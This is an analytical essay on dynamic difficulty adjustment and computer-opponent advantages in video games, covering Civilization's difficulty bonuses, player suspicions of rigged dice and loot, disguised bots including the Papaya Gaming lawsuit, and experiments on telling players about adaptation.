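Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, reported that players found a game more immersive with an adaptive timer they didn't know about. Later experiments have varied what players know about an adjustment. Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024), in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, reviewed the field, found mixed results, and blamed them on an "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory".

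One problem is that researchers measure different kinds of difficulty. *Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study with 19 students, distinguishes objective difficulty (the chance of failing a task) from subjective difficulty (which reflects players' own views of how they did). A game that adjusts itself by counting the player's deaths responds only to objective difficulty.

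Letting players choose the difficulty may matter more than matching it to their skill. Cutting and colleagues describe a large study of an online maths game in which people played longer the easier it was. In a follow-up, people played longest at a moderate difficulty only when they had consciously chosen the setting. Robb and Zhang cite a memory game that players enjoyed more when they controlled the difficulty, although they performed better when the game controlled it. In a 2008 column for Game Developer, Ernest Adams conceded that a fixed setting can't keep pace with a player's improvement, but argued that letting players choose among several settings eases that problem.

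## When do players accept an opponent's extra advantages?

The difficulty level in a strategy game usually sets how much extra the computer gets. The program plans worse than a practised human, so on higher levels the studio gives it cheaper armies, faster research or a head start.

Computer opponents need extra advantages more in *Civilization* than in many strategy games because it is turn-based. Human players can think about each move for as long as they like, while in a real-time game they have to watch several places at once and can click only so fast, which helps the program keep up. The series therefore gives the computer's empires discounts on units, buildings and technology, as Soren Johnson explained in his 2009 column for *Game Developer*. The discounts grow with the difficulty level.

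### How much the computer gets in *Civilization VI*

On Deity, the top level of *Civilization VI* (2016), each rival gets 32 percent more science, culture and faith, and 80 percent more gold. PCGamesN's *How Civilization 7 could make its AI fight smarter* also lists 4 extra points of combat strength for every unit and three free settlers (the units that found cities), while the human starts with one.

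In the forum thread *Which file governs AI difficulty bonuses*, a player traced most of these numbers to a simple rule in the game's files. Each level above Prince, the neutral setting, adds the same amount again:

| Level | Science, culture and faith | Gold and production | Combat strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King | +8% | +20% | +1 |
| Emperor | +16% | +40% | +2 |
| Immortal | +24% | +60% | +3 |
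| Deity | +32% | +80% | +4 |

A fixed percentage bonus suits only part of a long game, because a good player's empire grows faster than the computer's. Suppose the computer's output starts 80 percent above the player's and grows by 2 percent a turn, while the player's grows by 3 percent. The player catches up after about 60 turns and is about 80 percent ahead after another 60.

According to PCGamesN, an aggressive neighbour on Deity can make the game unwinnable early on, but a player who survives will outgrow the computer and find the last few eras as tedious as on any other level. The article suggests increasing the computer's bonuses from era to era, which some player-made mods already do.

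Extra resources don't make the program better at choosing moves. According to Game8's *Civ 7 Difficulty Levels Explained*, the game's difficulty levels don't change the AI's behaviour, though they can appear to. In GeneralZift's forum thread *Customisable Difficulties*, one player wrote that Deity opponents usually seemed far more aggressive, but wondered whether this was a placebo effect. Others replied that the bonuses give the computer bigger armies, so the same program rates its neighbours as weak and attacks them.

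### Which bonuses players resented

Johnson reports that the discounts never caused much anger. They were too small to notice from one turn to the next, and players who looked into the details usually understood why the computer needed them.

Players disliked two other advantages that the computer had in the original *Civilization* (1991). It could create free units in the "fog of war", the part of the map that the player's units can't currently see. It also occasionally received a finished Wonder, a building such as the Pyramids. Only one empire can own each Wonder, so giving one to a rival could waste many turns of the player's work.

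A discount can also make the player lose a Wonder. If a Wonder needs 200 units of production and the player's city makes 10 a turn, the player needs 20 turns to build it. A rival city with the same output and a 20 percent discount needs only 16. If the rival starts three turns after the player, it finishes on turn 19, when the player has already put 190 units into the Wonder. The player would lose just as much if the rival were given the Wonder for free on that turn. Yet Johnson says players accepted losing to the "slow drip of steady bonuses", while an instant Wonder "felt entirely different".

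More generally, he argues that a single event with a hidden cause can look as if the computer arranged it, so developers of sports games, for instance, have to watch how often a random fumble or a badly timed error hurts the player.

Players also felt cheated in two cases where the computer got nothing extra. In one, the computer attacked a human player who was leading in 1900 AD. Johnson calls this a legitimate strategy, but players were right to feel singled out, because the program's rule applied only to the human until *Civilization III* removed the distinction.

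The other case was the free trade in technology that made the computer's empires in *Civilization III* look like a cartel, although they were not singling out the human. An empire that sells a technology still has it, so almost any price is worth taking from a neighbour too poor to pay more. If six rivals each discover a different technology every ten turns and sell them all to one another, each gains six, while a human who researches alone gains one. The human could trade too, but to an outsider, six empires advancing in step look as if they are conspiring. *Civilization IV* restricted this trade to make the opponents seem fairer, which also made them play worse.

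### Size, visibility and lost work

Several explanations would fit Johnson's contrast between the discounts and the other advantages. The discounts were small and hard to see, they came with a level the player had chosen, and they didn't abruptly destroy what the player had built.

The evidence can't separate these cleanly. It is designers' experience, supplemented by what players write on forums, and nobody ran a controlled comparison in which only one of these things changed. A studio could do so by giving two groups of players rivals with the same total bonus, as a steady discount for one group and as occasional free buildings for the other. Until somebody does, the best available test is to see which explanations survive all of Johnson's cases:

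| Case | Extra resources? | Did something look wrong? | Lost work? | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discounts | Yes | Rarely | Gradually, if at all | Tolerated |
| Wonder lost to a rival with discounts | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Tolerated |
| Free units under the fog | Yes | Yes | No | Resented |
| Instant Wonder | Yes | Yes | Often | Resented |
| War on the leading human | No | Yes | Possibly | Resented |
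| Free trade between rivals | No | Yes | No | Resented |

Size is a poor explanation of which advantages players accept if it means total value. A city that makes 10 units of production a turn for 100 turns can normally build 1,000 units' worth of goods. With a 20 percent discount it can build 1,250, and the extra 250 is enough for six soldiers at 40 each. That is for a single city, so the discount, which players tolerated, was probably worth more than many of the advantages they resented. Size is a better explanation if it means how much arrives at once, but even then it can't explain the anger over trade, which gave the computer nothing that the rules didn't allow.

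Lost work also explains only part of players' resentment. They accepted losing a Wonder to a rival that built it at a discount, but not to one that received it instantly, though they lost the same turns of labour either way. They also resented a free army appearing under the fog, which destroyed no work when it appeared. Losing work probably makes a suspicious event hurt more, but by itself it seems to be an ordinary risk of racing for a prize. The player can start earlier next time or choose a Wonder that nobody else wants, but neither helps against a rival that can receive the building at any moment.

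The explanation that fits best is that players object when they see something that looks wrong, largely regardless of whether the studio hid the advantage. The free units appeared out of sight, but the player could meet them a turn later and work out that no city had had time to build them. The trading was visible, and only the even-handed rule behind it was hidden. In both cases the player saw a result without an acceptable reason for it.

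This explanation is nearly circular, because "looked wrong" means almost the same thing as "resented". It is still useful to a designer, because it predicts that players will accept the same bonus more readily if the game supplies the reason. A small example comes from the *Civilization VI* thread *What exactly are the advantages of each difficulty?*, where a player on Immortal noticed that the game labelled 3 points of an enemy unit's combat strength as coming from "difficulty". Another player was glad to see such a bonus. The game allows only one military unit on each tile, so an opponent with nothing but extra production would just cover the map with weak units.

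Johnson argues that "transparency is the antidote to suspicion and distrust", and cites *Mario Kart*'s items as help that players accept because they can see how it works. His best case for hidden help, though, is a discount that most players never noticed. Apparently, players can accept an advantage either because they understand it or because they never notice it.

The second kind of acceptance may not last. In *I'm so glad Firaxis addressed the AI problem in Civ 7*, a player describes invading the computer's empires late in a game and finding many cities with only a few farms and districts. The rivals had looked like capable builders from a distance, but the player decided that they had been "just playing against hidden bonuses". The bonuses were no larger than before, but the player had now seen how little the computer had done with them.

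A player can understand the reason for these advantages and still not accept them. In *Diecast #304*, the critic Shamus Young (2020) printed a letter to his podcast from a listener who signed as Mobius. Mobius writes "I hate it" about opponents that cheat, despite working in software, knowing why good AI is rare, and granting that a really strong opponent might be no fun.

Mobius objected to opponents that get free resources or ignore the fog of war. An information bonus may be harder to accept, because it makes some of the player's choices pointless. A rival with 20 percent more gold can buy more soldiers, but it is still vulnerable to an ambush, a bluff or a hidden army. If it can see the whole map, these tactics can't work, and the player may spend hours trying them.

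### Telling players, and letting them choose

*StarCraft II* (2010), Blizzard's real-time war game, names its strongest opponents Cheater 1, Cheater 2 and Cheater 3. All three can see the whole map, so they can see a surprise attack coming. Cheater 2 also gathers resources faster than a human could, and Cheater 3 gathers them faster still. Because of the names, players know before the match that these opponents cheat, and those who want a fair match can choose the level below Cheater 1.

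The AI in the original *Age of Empires II* (1999) got extra resources on its hardest setting. The makers of the *Definitive Edition* (2019) promoted a new AI that doesn't cheat, meaning that it gets no extra resources or vision. It still has an advantage in a real-time game, because it can give orders all over the map without moving a mouse. A studio can promise an AI that doesn't cheat only if the AI plays well enough without help, and *Civilization*'s does not against experienced players.

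Choosing a difficulty level seems to soften complaints. In *Peaceful Play in ToT*, a thread from 2026, a regular Deity player objected that the game pushed peaceful empires into war. The same player thought it would be fair to reply that they could lower the difficulty, and expected to do so in the next game. But players of the original *Civilization* had also chosen a level, and the instant Wonders still angered them. A level includes several advantages, and someone who chooses a harder game hasn't necessarily agreed to each of them.

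In June 2025, Firaxis added a custom difficulty setting to *Civilization VII* (2025), alongside the six standard levels, that lets players adjust the computer's advantages separately. Firaxis' *Update Check-In* (2025) promised separate control over systems such as economy, combat and expansion, and Firaxis' *Update 1.2.2* (2025) suggests the setting for people who enjoy Deity's challenge in combat but dislike its economic bonuses. A player in GeneralZift's thread wanted the reverse, because they found war on Deity a boring grind but thought the computer needed its economic bonuses to get anywhere near a human's growth.

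GeneralZift had started that thread to propose customisable difficulty, not knowing that the game already had it. The individual settings were easy to miss because they appeared only after the player changed the general difficulty to "Custom", which came after Deity in the list. According to Firaxis' support page *Can't Find Custom AI Difficulty Settings*, the studio fixed this in an update that September.

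Some players give the computer larger advantages than the studio does. Taefin released *Taefin's More AI Cheats*, a modification for an early version of *Civilization VII* that raised the computer's bonuses on Deity from 80 percent to 120, and its gold bonus to 200. Taefin was unsure how the game applied the production bonus, and thought that a value above 99 percent might be making the computer's units free. If so, the computer had much the same advantage that players resented in 1991. Taefin met far larger armies than usual, lost a good part of an invasion force to elephants, and clearly enjoyed writing about the war.

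One enthusiast's report is weak evidence about players in general, and people who write such modifications, or who play on Deity at all, are unusually keen on a hard game. According to the Epic Games Store's *Sid Meier's Civilization VII* page, 3 percent of players there have won a game on that level, though others will have tried and lost. Still, Taefin's acceptance of the bonus is hard to explain by size, visibility or lost work, because the bonus was enormous, its effects were obvious, and it killed units that had taken many turns to build. The main difference from the original *Civilization* is that Taefin had set the bonus personally.

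Firaxis publishes exact figures for some of the computer's advantages. Its March 2025 patch notes for *Civilization VII* list how much experience the computer's army commanders earn at each difficulty level, from 20 percent less than normal on the lowest to 100 percent more on Deity, the highest. Around the game's release, players reported a combat bonus of 8 points on Deity, twice that of *Civilization VI*, at a time when upgrading a basic soldier added about 5. Despite the bigger bonus, bumpyglint, in *Is this the easiest Civ game ever vs the Deity AI*, found these opponents easier to destroy than earlier ones, partly because the new game divides history into separate ages, which limits how far an early lead can grow.

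These figures may be out of date. Firaxis' *Update 1.4.0*, the notes for a major revision in May 2026, lists no change to the difficulty bonuses, but it leaves out hundreds of smaller adjustments. Firaxis' *Civilization VII Game Updates* (2026) lists no change to the bonuses in later updates through November 18, 2026.

Firaxis has also tried to narrow the gap between players and the AI that the AI's extra advantages are meant to offset. The studio found that on the higher difficulty levels, players could exploit percentage bonuses that added up, while the AI struggled to keep pace. For example, ten bonuses of 10 percent double a city's output, but only for someone who plans well enough to collect all ten. The developers reviewed the whole game and removed almost all of these percentage bonuses.

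## Can players tell when a game is rigged?

A player judging whether a game is rigged can miss real manipulation or see it in a fair game. Both error rates matter, because a player who calls every game rigged will never miss a rigged one, but we can't use those accusations to tell rigged games from fair ones.

Players can fail to notice that a game has been made harder, and they can also suspect cheating when there is none. When Namco switched a *Pac-Man* machine to a harder setting, people in the arcade thought they were having an off day. Players of *Puzzle Quest* were sure the computer was cheating, even though it followed the same rules as they did.

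### Who gets the lucky drops?

Steve Fawkner, who created *Puzzle Quest*, recalls in *AI cheating in Gems of War* that testers were already complaining that the AI cheated before the game came out. He sometimes felt the same way, even though he had written the AI in two hours and knew it didn't cheat.

The studio therefore had the game log every lucky drop for each side. It also built a version that secretly favoured the human. Testers rated who had been luckier on a scale from 1 (the player, by far) to 9 (the computer, by far), where 5 meant equal luck:

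| Lucky drops in the log | Typical rating |
|---|---|
| Computer had over 20% more | 9 |
| Roughly equal | 7 |
| Human had about twice as many | 5 |

In a second round, ten testers tried to count each side's lucky drops as they played. One was accurate to within about 10 percent for both sides. Four counted the computer's drops accurately but missed between 10 and 80 percent of their own. The other five overcounted the computer's drops and undercounted their own.

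Errors of this size could explain the ratings. If each side gets ten lucky drops and the player fails to notice 45 percent of their own, the computer seems to have had nearly twice as many (10 to 5.5).

Fawkner gives all these figures from memory, and as the accused game's creator he is not neutral. But the studio published the relevant code for two later games, *Puzzle Quest 2* and *Galactrix*, so that anyone could check it. Another game, *Gems of War*, does cheat on normal difficulty, though in the player's favour, by withholding lucky drops from the computer. Players who accuse it of favouring the computer are reporting the opposite of what it does.

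Besides miscounting, players can suspect cheating because the computer sees moves they miss. Justin Libby, an engineer at Demiurge Studios (2015), read the code of the related *Marvel Puzzle Quest* to find out whether it cheated. The computer chose the swap that lined up the most tiles, counting no more than four, and broke ties in favour of charging one of its abilities. It didn't plan ahead, and it couldn't recognise some five-tile matches that a person would see. But people often overlook a match of four and the computer never did, so it seemed cleverer than it was. Its programmer never got round to improving it, partly because players already thought it was too good.

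### Accusations against backgammon programs

In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board by rolling dice. Since at least 1991, people have accused backgammon programs of fixing the dice. In *Computer Dice*, Fredrik Dahl defends his own program, Jellyfish, and the page links to similar disputes about at least eight other programs.

Jeff Rollason, whose company AI Factory makes the app *Backgammon Free*, counted 1,030 accusations of cheating in the two years to August 2023. The company has also received death threats. The accusers were 0.04 percent of users but wrote about 40 percent of the reviews, so suspicion looks widespread to anyone who reads them.

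About 120,000 people play the app each day. The company simulated that many players, each playing 20 rounds with fair dice, to see what chance alone would do. Players value doubles because they allow twice the usual movement, and 688 of the simulated players got 40 percent or less of the doubles in their games. A real player with such a streak could complain and cite accurate figures, even though the dice were fair. The simulation doesn't show that the players who complained had such streaks, but a fair game this popular will always have some players who do.

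Rollason's other explanation is that players are often right that the computer keeps rolling well, but the cause is its skill. A strong program arranges its pieces so that many different rolls will help it. If nothing blocks the way, a piece can move exactly six spaces with 17 of the 36 possible rolls, because the player may use either die or both. It can move exactly seven spaces with only 6 of them. A program that usually needs to move six spaces will therefore get a useful roll nearly three times as often as an opponent who usually needs to move seven, with the same dice.

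### Why casual play can't settle the question

In *Game Developer*, Johnson gave the computer's chance of a free match in *Puzzle Quest* as 2 percent. Suppose the game secretly doubled that to 4 percent. In a duel with 50 drops, the computer would then average two free matches instead of one. A player who suspected cheating after seeing two or more would catch the rigged game in 60 percent of duels, but would also wrongly accuse the fair one in 26 percent.

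Most of this player's accusations could still be wrong. If 10 of 100 games are rigged and the player fights one duel in each of the 100, the player will correctly accuse about 6 games of being rigged and wrongly accuse about 24.

A reliable test needs more drops. A common standard is to accuse a fair game no more than 5 percent of the time and catch a rigged one 80 percent of the time. If *p* is the fair rate and *q* is the suspected one, the number of drops required is approximately

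*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*q* − *p*)]²

The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.04, the result is about 390 drops, or eight duels. Over those drops, a fair game would produce about 8 free matches and the rigged one about 16. The player should become suspicious at 13. Smaller biases take far longer to detect. If the true rate were 2.5 percent, the test would need about 5,200 drops, or more than a hundred duels.

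Even eight duels are hard to record accurately, because the player has to note every drop, including those that do nothing. Fawkner's testers miscounted even when he asked them to keep count. The player also has to choose a stopping point in advance and exclude the streak that first made them suspicious, because including it would inflate the count.

Even if everyone did this perfectly, about 500 of 10,000 people testing a fair game would find apparent evidence of cheating, and they would be the most likely to post their results.

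### The adaptive AI that wasn't there

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, tested whether telling people about an adjustment was enough to make them perceive one. They used *Don't Starve*, in which the player gathers food and materials to survive in a randomly generated wilderness.

In the first experiment, 21 students played two 20-minute sessions. The researchers told them, in vague terms, that an adaptive AI would match the world to their skill in one of the sessions, and varied which session came first. Neither session had an adaptive AI, and the only difference was the random map.

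The students reported feeling more immersed in the game during the supposedly adaptive session, scoring an average of 119.9 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 111.9 for the other session (p = 0.011). One wrote that the AI "seemed to present me with resources as needed", while another complained that it produced monsters too soon for a beginner. Eleven students found the "adaptive" session harder and ten found it easier, which is about what we would expect from random maps.

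Students who compare two sessions may go looking for differences, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 40 new participants played only one session each. They told half of them about the adaptive AI and told the others nothing. The first group again reported more immersion, with an average of 124.2 against 116.0 (p = 0.019). The groups also differed in how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements about the game:

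| Statement | Told nothing | Told of adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| It changed when I was doing too well or too badly | 1.90 | 3.20 |
| It matched the challenge to my skills | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| It generated things my character needed at the time | 3.05 | 3.90 |

On the questionnaire in the first experiment, ten students answered that the game had adapted to them and five answered that it hadn't, although Denisova and Cairns write that everyone was convinced by the end. Two who knew more about AI said they had been sceptical.

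People also have good reason to trust a researcher who tells them how a game works. The experiments show that players given a false belief can easily find evidence for it, but not how often players would form one unprompted. The last row of the table suggests that they sometimes might, because even people who had been told nothing gave a false statement a middling score. Denisova and Cairns later ran similar experiments that included real adaptation, reported in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*.

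### Slower reading when the rules change

There is less experimental evidence on how well players detect real changes. In *Invisible Dynamic Mechanic Adjustment in Virtual Reality Games*, Robertson, Cardona-Rivera and Young (2020) used short interactive stories set in the Wild West to test whether people notice when a game breaks its own rules.

In one story, the player sells a fake medicine. The player reads that it can't heal anything and usually makes people sick, then chooses which of two dying men to give it to. The man who gets it dies in the consistent version and recovers in the inconsistent one. Each participant read ten stories, one line at a time. In the last seven, the researchers timed how long participants took to read the sentence that revealed the outcome.

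The researchers recruited 115 people online and kept the 86 who answered at least half of ten simple questions correctly. On average, these participants took 2,302 milliseconds to read an outcome that broke the rules and 2,058 to read one that didn't. The difference of 244 milliseconds was statistically significant (p = 0.017) and similar to what earlier reading studies had found.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that players "actively" notice such changes, but the reading times support only the weaker claim that the contradiction took extra effort to process. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed a change in the rules, and someone can pause over a surprising sentence without deciding that the rules have changed, let alone that the game is unfair.

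The difference was also small compared with the variation in reading times, which had a standard deviation of more than 1,100 milliseconds in both groups. If the times roughly followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen inconsistent outcome would take longer to read than a randomly chosen consistent one only about 56 percent of the time. Although there is an effect on average, a single slow reading is therefore almost no evidence that the person noticed the inconsistency.

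The study's attention check was also weak, because someone guessing at random on the yes-or-no questions would have had about a 62 percent chance of passing. The statistical test appears to have treated seven readings by the same person as if from seven different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

The contradiction in these stories was also unusually plain, because the text broke a rule it had stated a few sentences earlier. Most hidden help doesn't contradict anything players know. When Hamlet leaves a health pack around the next corner, for example, the player has no rule to compare it with. We therefore can't infer from the study how often players miss adjustments of that kind.

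### How players find proof

Players can get better evidence than their impressions. They can time a rival car over the same stretch of track, as in the rubber-banding test described earlier, or read the game's files, as Mirado did to find the hidden bonuses in *XCOM 2*. The files contain the exact rule if it is stored on the player's machine.

Some programs let players test for rigged dice by replaying a game under the same conditions. A backgammon program usually starts its random number generator from a number called the seed, which determines every later roll. Robertie's *Mastering Backgammon* describes a test in which the testers fixed the seed in Jellyfish, wrote down the rolls, and played again with moves that would be foolish for anyone who didn't know what was coming. Jellyfish could have changed the rolls to exploit these moves, but the dice came up exactly as before.

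Rollason's company has since let players set the seed in its app. They can also swap the dice, so that they get the rolls the computer had last time. Swapping guards against a subtler trick, in which the program doesn't alter the rolls during play but starts from a seed that favours it. Someone who replayed many games rigged this way with the dice swapped would usually get the better rolls.

Other developers offer different kinds of proof. The manual for GNU Backgammon, a free program, tells doubters to roll real dice and enter the results. In *Please convince me GNU does not cheat!*, Shaw (2005) told one doubter that anyone could read the source code, and that people who wanted to see cheating could turn on an option called Dice Manipulation. BGBlitz's *Let's talk money!* offers $1,000 to anyone who can show that the program's dice are unfair.

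When players can't control the game, they can pool their records. This worked in *Destiny 2*, an online shooter by Bungie in which weapons drop with random bonuses called perks. In October 2024, players kept replaying one dungeon to get a grenade launcher with two perks, Envious Arsenal and Bait and Switch, but hardly anyone got it.

If a launcher has six possible perks in each of two columns, any particular pair should appear once in 36 drops on average. About one player in 17 would get 100 launchers without that pair by chance. Thousands of drops from many players would be much more informative than one player's 100.

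PC Gamer's *Destiny 2 players have spent the last week trying to prove* describes how a fan site, Light.gg, gathered data from players' inventories. Two perks were each among the two most common in their columns, yet the pair wasn't among the eight most common combinations. Players tend to keep weapons they want and destroy the rest, so the inventories should have contained more of this pair than chance would produce, which made its low ranking more suspicious. But early tests with data from thousands of runs were inconclusive.

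Bungie replied on October 21 that it wasn't favouring any perks on these weapons, as Kotaku's *A Destiny 2 conspiracy theory gets to the heart* reports. Players kept collecting data and found the same pattern on other weapons. According to The Game Post's *No Intentional Perk Weighting*, perks that were further apart in the game's data were less likely to appear together.

*The Perk Weighting Issue* (Friedland, 2024) explains that Bungie simulated almost 100,000 drops of the launcher and confirmed the players' findings. Each perk was equally likely on its own, but some pairs were common and others almost impossible. The game drew each perk from a separate seed, and the seeds for neighbouring perks were often consecutive numbers, which left a pattern in the results.

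Bungie had missed the bug because, after earlier complaints, it had checked only the weapon settings, which were correct. The bug also made some desirable pairs easier to get, and players had less reason to complain about those. Bungie fixed the problem by multiplying the inputs by large prime numbers to spread the seeds out. The players had proved that the odds were uneven, but they were wrong to think Bungie was deliberately making the best weapons rare to keep them playing.

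### Bots that pose as people

In an online game, the evidence of rigging may be on the company's servers, where players can't read it. This makes it easier for the company to pass off bots (computer-controlled players) as human opponents.

Soon after the team shooter *Marvel Rivals* came out in December 2024, one player spent several days testing whether it put bots in matches. Dexerto's *Marvel Rivals player proves devs snuck bots into Quickplay matches* reports that after two losses in a row, the player was likely to face six bots and have two more as teammates. All the bots had level 1 accounts with profiles marked "restricted access", whereas a human's hidden profile is marked "limited access". The different label is strong evidence that bots were present, but the claim about two losses rests on one person's matches.

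These bots gave the losing player an easier match without asking. VideoGamer's *Marvel Rivals’ bot controversy exposed by players* adds that the game penalised people who left. Joshua Robertson, in *Marvel Rivals Players Are Furious Over "Deceitful" Attempts To Make Bot Matches*, later reported that NetEase, the game's developer, still hadn't confirmed or denied using bots, and that players were angry about changes that made the bots look more human.

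In August 2026, players of *Fortnite*, a shooter with 100 participants per match, complained that too many of them were bots. Berlik (2026), in *Epic ma problemy?*, reports an automated count that a fan called Au5la shared. A typical match in earlier seasons had about 58 to 65 humans, but some matches in the new season had only 25. Epic Games, the studio, hadn't confirmed the figures, and we can't infer from the worst matches how many humans a typical match in the new season had.

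The best-documented case involves Papaya Gaming, whose mobile games, such as *Solitaire Cash*, charge people to enter tournaments for cash prizes. Its competitor Skillz sued it for false advertising in 2024. The judge's opinion in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, 2025) describes two types of bot that Papaya used from 2019 until at least November 2023. "Liquidity bots" filled empty places so that tournaments finished sooner. In tournaments with "tailored bots", every opponent was a bot, and Papaya set the bots' scores so that the human finished in a chosen place.

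*False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (Tushnet, 2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between 2021 and 2024, Papaya used tailored bots in over 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of the total. It could let a player on a losing streak win to keep them paying. More than half of its roughly 11 million human players entered at least one tournament that Papaya had arranged for them to lose.

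Players had almost no way to detect Papaya's bots. The bots were scores with usernames and profiles attached, and didn't play the game, so there were no clumsy movements to reveal them. When customers asked, Papaya told them more than 200 times that it didn't use bots. It also closed the accounts of two people who had voiced suspicions, and an executive said one of them "smells like trouble". Papaya had a policy of removing posts about bots from its Facebook group.

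Papaya argued that it made less money from tournaments with bots, because bots paid no entry fees. Its experts said the bots had increased the prize money going to humans. In April 2026, a jury awarded Skillz $420 million. In July, the court ordered Papaya to pay $719 million, based on its profits from the deception. It refused to ban bots because the case was about false advertising, not the use of bots itself. Papaya has since entered insolvency proceedings in Israel. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that in October a US bankruptcy court restricted payments from Papaya's American accounts while Skillz tried to collect.

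Nobody could have told from the number of accusations which game was rigged. Rollason's backgammon app, which an independent testing laboratory had certified as fair, drew 1,030 accusations in reviews over two years. Papaya, which was fixing hundreds of millions of results, issued about 200 denials through customer service over about three years. The two figures count different things, and many of Papaya's customers may have had doubts without asking.

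### The lawsuit over EA's sports games

In November 2020, some players also brought a class action against EA over suspected DDA, *Zajonc v. Electronic Arts*. The case involved three series, *Madden NFL*, *FIFA* and *NHL*, according to Esports and the Law's *Electronic Arts Sports Games AI Difficulty Adjustment Class Action*.

The dispute was about Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a team of athletes and can buy random packs to try to get better ones. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, players claimed that EA secretly made athletes perform worse than their listed abilities, which would push people to buy more packs. EA owned a patent on DDA and had used the technique to keep people playing a mobile puzzle game, which gave the suspicion some basis but didn't show that the sports games used it.

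EA denied the claim. EA says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it gave the plaintiffs detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team had no such system. The plaintiffs voluntarily dropped the case in 2021, on February 11 according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*.

No court ruled on whether the allegation was true. The plaintiffs had a strong incentive to find evidence and better access to it than ordinary players, so their decision to drop the case counts in EA's favour. But people can drop lawsuits for other reasons, and EA's statement doesn't include the technical information, so other players can't check its claims.

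EA also promised never to use its DDA technology in the three sports series, or to help or hinder players in the online multiplayer modes of any of its games. The promise doesn't cover the single-player modes of its other games.

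## Does telling players about an adjustment spoil it?

Studios that hide an adjustment usually assume that players would enjoy the game less if they knew about it. The placebo experiments gave some reason to doubt this, because people felt more immersed when they believed a game was adapting to them. But the game in those experiments wasn't adapting, so the players had no real help to resent. In 2019, Denisova and Cairns published two experiments that varied both the adjustment and what players knew about it.

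### A clock that slows down for weak players

The first experiment used *Nightmares*, a game about a boy whose toys turn into zombies. The player shoots the toys and tries to score as many points as possible in 90 seconds. In the adaptive version, the clock on the screen runs slower for players scoring badly and faster for players scoring well.

Denisova and Cairns had already tried this in 2015 with 42 players, without telling them. They changed the clock's speed by a factor of 1.4, so its 90 seconds could last from 72 to 108. No player reported noticing the change. Players with the adaptive clock scored an average of 121.1 on the immersion questionnaire, compared with 113.5 for players with an ordinary clock.

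For the new experiment they recruited 120 people and gave half of them the adaptive clock and half the ordinary one. Before play, they told a third of each half nothing about the clock, a third that it adjusted to the player's performance, and a third exactly how it adjusted. Both descriptions were false for people with the ordinary clock.

The adaptive clock and the information about it each raised immersion. With the other factor set aside, the clock explained about 16 percent of the variation in immersion, and the information explained about 8 percent. If knowing about the adjustment spoiled it, the clock would have raised immersion less for informed players than for uninformed ones, but Denisova and Cairns found no sign of this (p = 0.879).

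With only 20 people in each of the six groups, this result is less secure than the p-value suggests. Even if fully informing players had eliminated the clock's benefit, comparing them with uninformed players would have detected the difference only about half the time. The estimated difference was reassuringly close to zero, but the study could have missed a moderate loss of enjoyment.

The experiment also doesn't show how much a studio should explain. Fully informed players felt significantly more immersed than uninformed ones (p = 0.015), but the two informed groups hardly differed (p = 0.745). Denisova and Cairns conclude that more detail led to more immersion, but the comparison between the informed groups doesn't support that.

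Informed players also scored higher:

| What players knew about the clock | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 336 |
| That it adapted | 408 |
| How it adapted | 384 |

Only the middle group's advantage over the uninformed players was statistically significant. Some players said they had tried to use the clock, for example by stretching out the time to shoot more toys. That can't fully explain the benefit, because the information seemed to help players with the ordinary clock about as much, and they couldn't stretch the time. Perhaps players who expected the game to respond to them paid closer attention.

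The adaptive clock took up to 18 seconds away from the best players, but they didn't see it as holding them back. Denisova and Cairns suggest this was because the players had nobody else's score to compare with their own.

### Does the effect wear off?

Ninety seconds is too short for anyone to get tired of an adjustment, so the second experiment used a longer game, *Trick or Treat*, in which a girl collects sweets that monsters have stolen. Sixty people played it for two sessions of ten minutes. In the adaptive version, collecting most of the sweets on a level made the next level harder, and dying made the same level easier. The game adjusted the difficulty by changing the girl's health and strength and the distance at which monsters noticed her.

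This time half the players were told before the game that its difficulty would adapt, without precise details, and the other half were told nothing. Denisova and Cairns again found that immersion was higher with the adaptation (p = 0.002) and with the information (p = 0.003), with no significant interaction between the two (p = 0.18). The benefit of the information was about as large after 20 minutes as after 10.

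In the second experiment, informed players completed no more levels than the others, so the higher scores in *Nightmares* may have been peculiar to that game. Two of the five parts of the immersion questionnaire showed hints of an interaction, but with so many comparisons, a couple of low p-values could easily be due to chance.

Together the experiments are fairly good evidence that a short, neutral announcement doesn't ruin a single-player game. They provide little evidence about how someone who has spent 60 hours on a game and is proud of finishing it would react. The announcement also came from a researcher and described something that players could take for a helpful feature. Players might react worse to a message that the game had been making enemies miss.

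Seeing help as it happens may also affect players differently from being told about it beforehand. Lusty's student dissertation, *Assistance in Games* (2026), compared versions of a 3D platform game that had no assistance, invisible assistance or visible assistance. Invisible assistance always improved players' experience and their opinion of their own skill. One possible reason for a difference is that visible help draws attention to each failure. Someone who reads at the start that a game adapts can forget about it, as many of Denisova and Cairns's players seem to have done.

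### When only one player gets help

Denisova and Cairns's participants liked the idea of adaptation in single-player games but had reservations about it in games against other people. In those games, an adjustment usually helps one player at another's expense, and disclosing it lets both players know who needed help.

In *Effects of balancing for physical abilities* (2014), Kathrin Gerling and colleagues compared three ways of evening out differences in physical ability between pairs of people playing a dance game. The explicit method that commercial games commonly use lowered players' self-esteem and made them feel less close to each other. Hidden balancing raised self-esteem and narrowed the gap in scores, without affecting who won.

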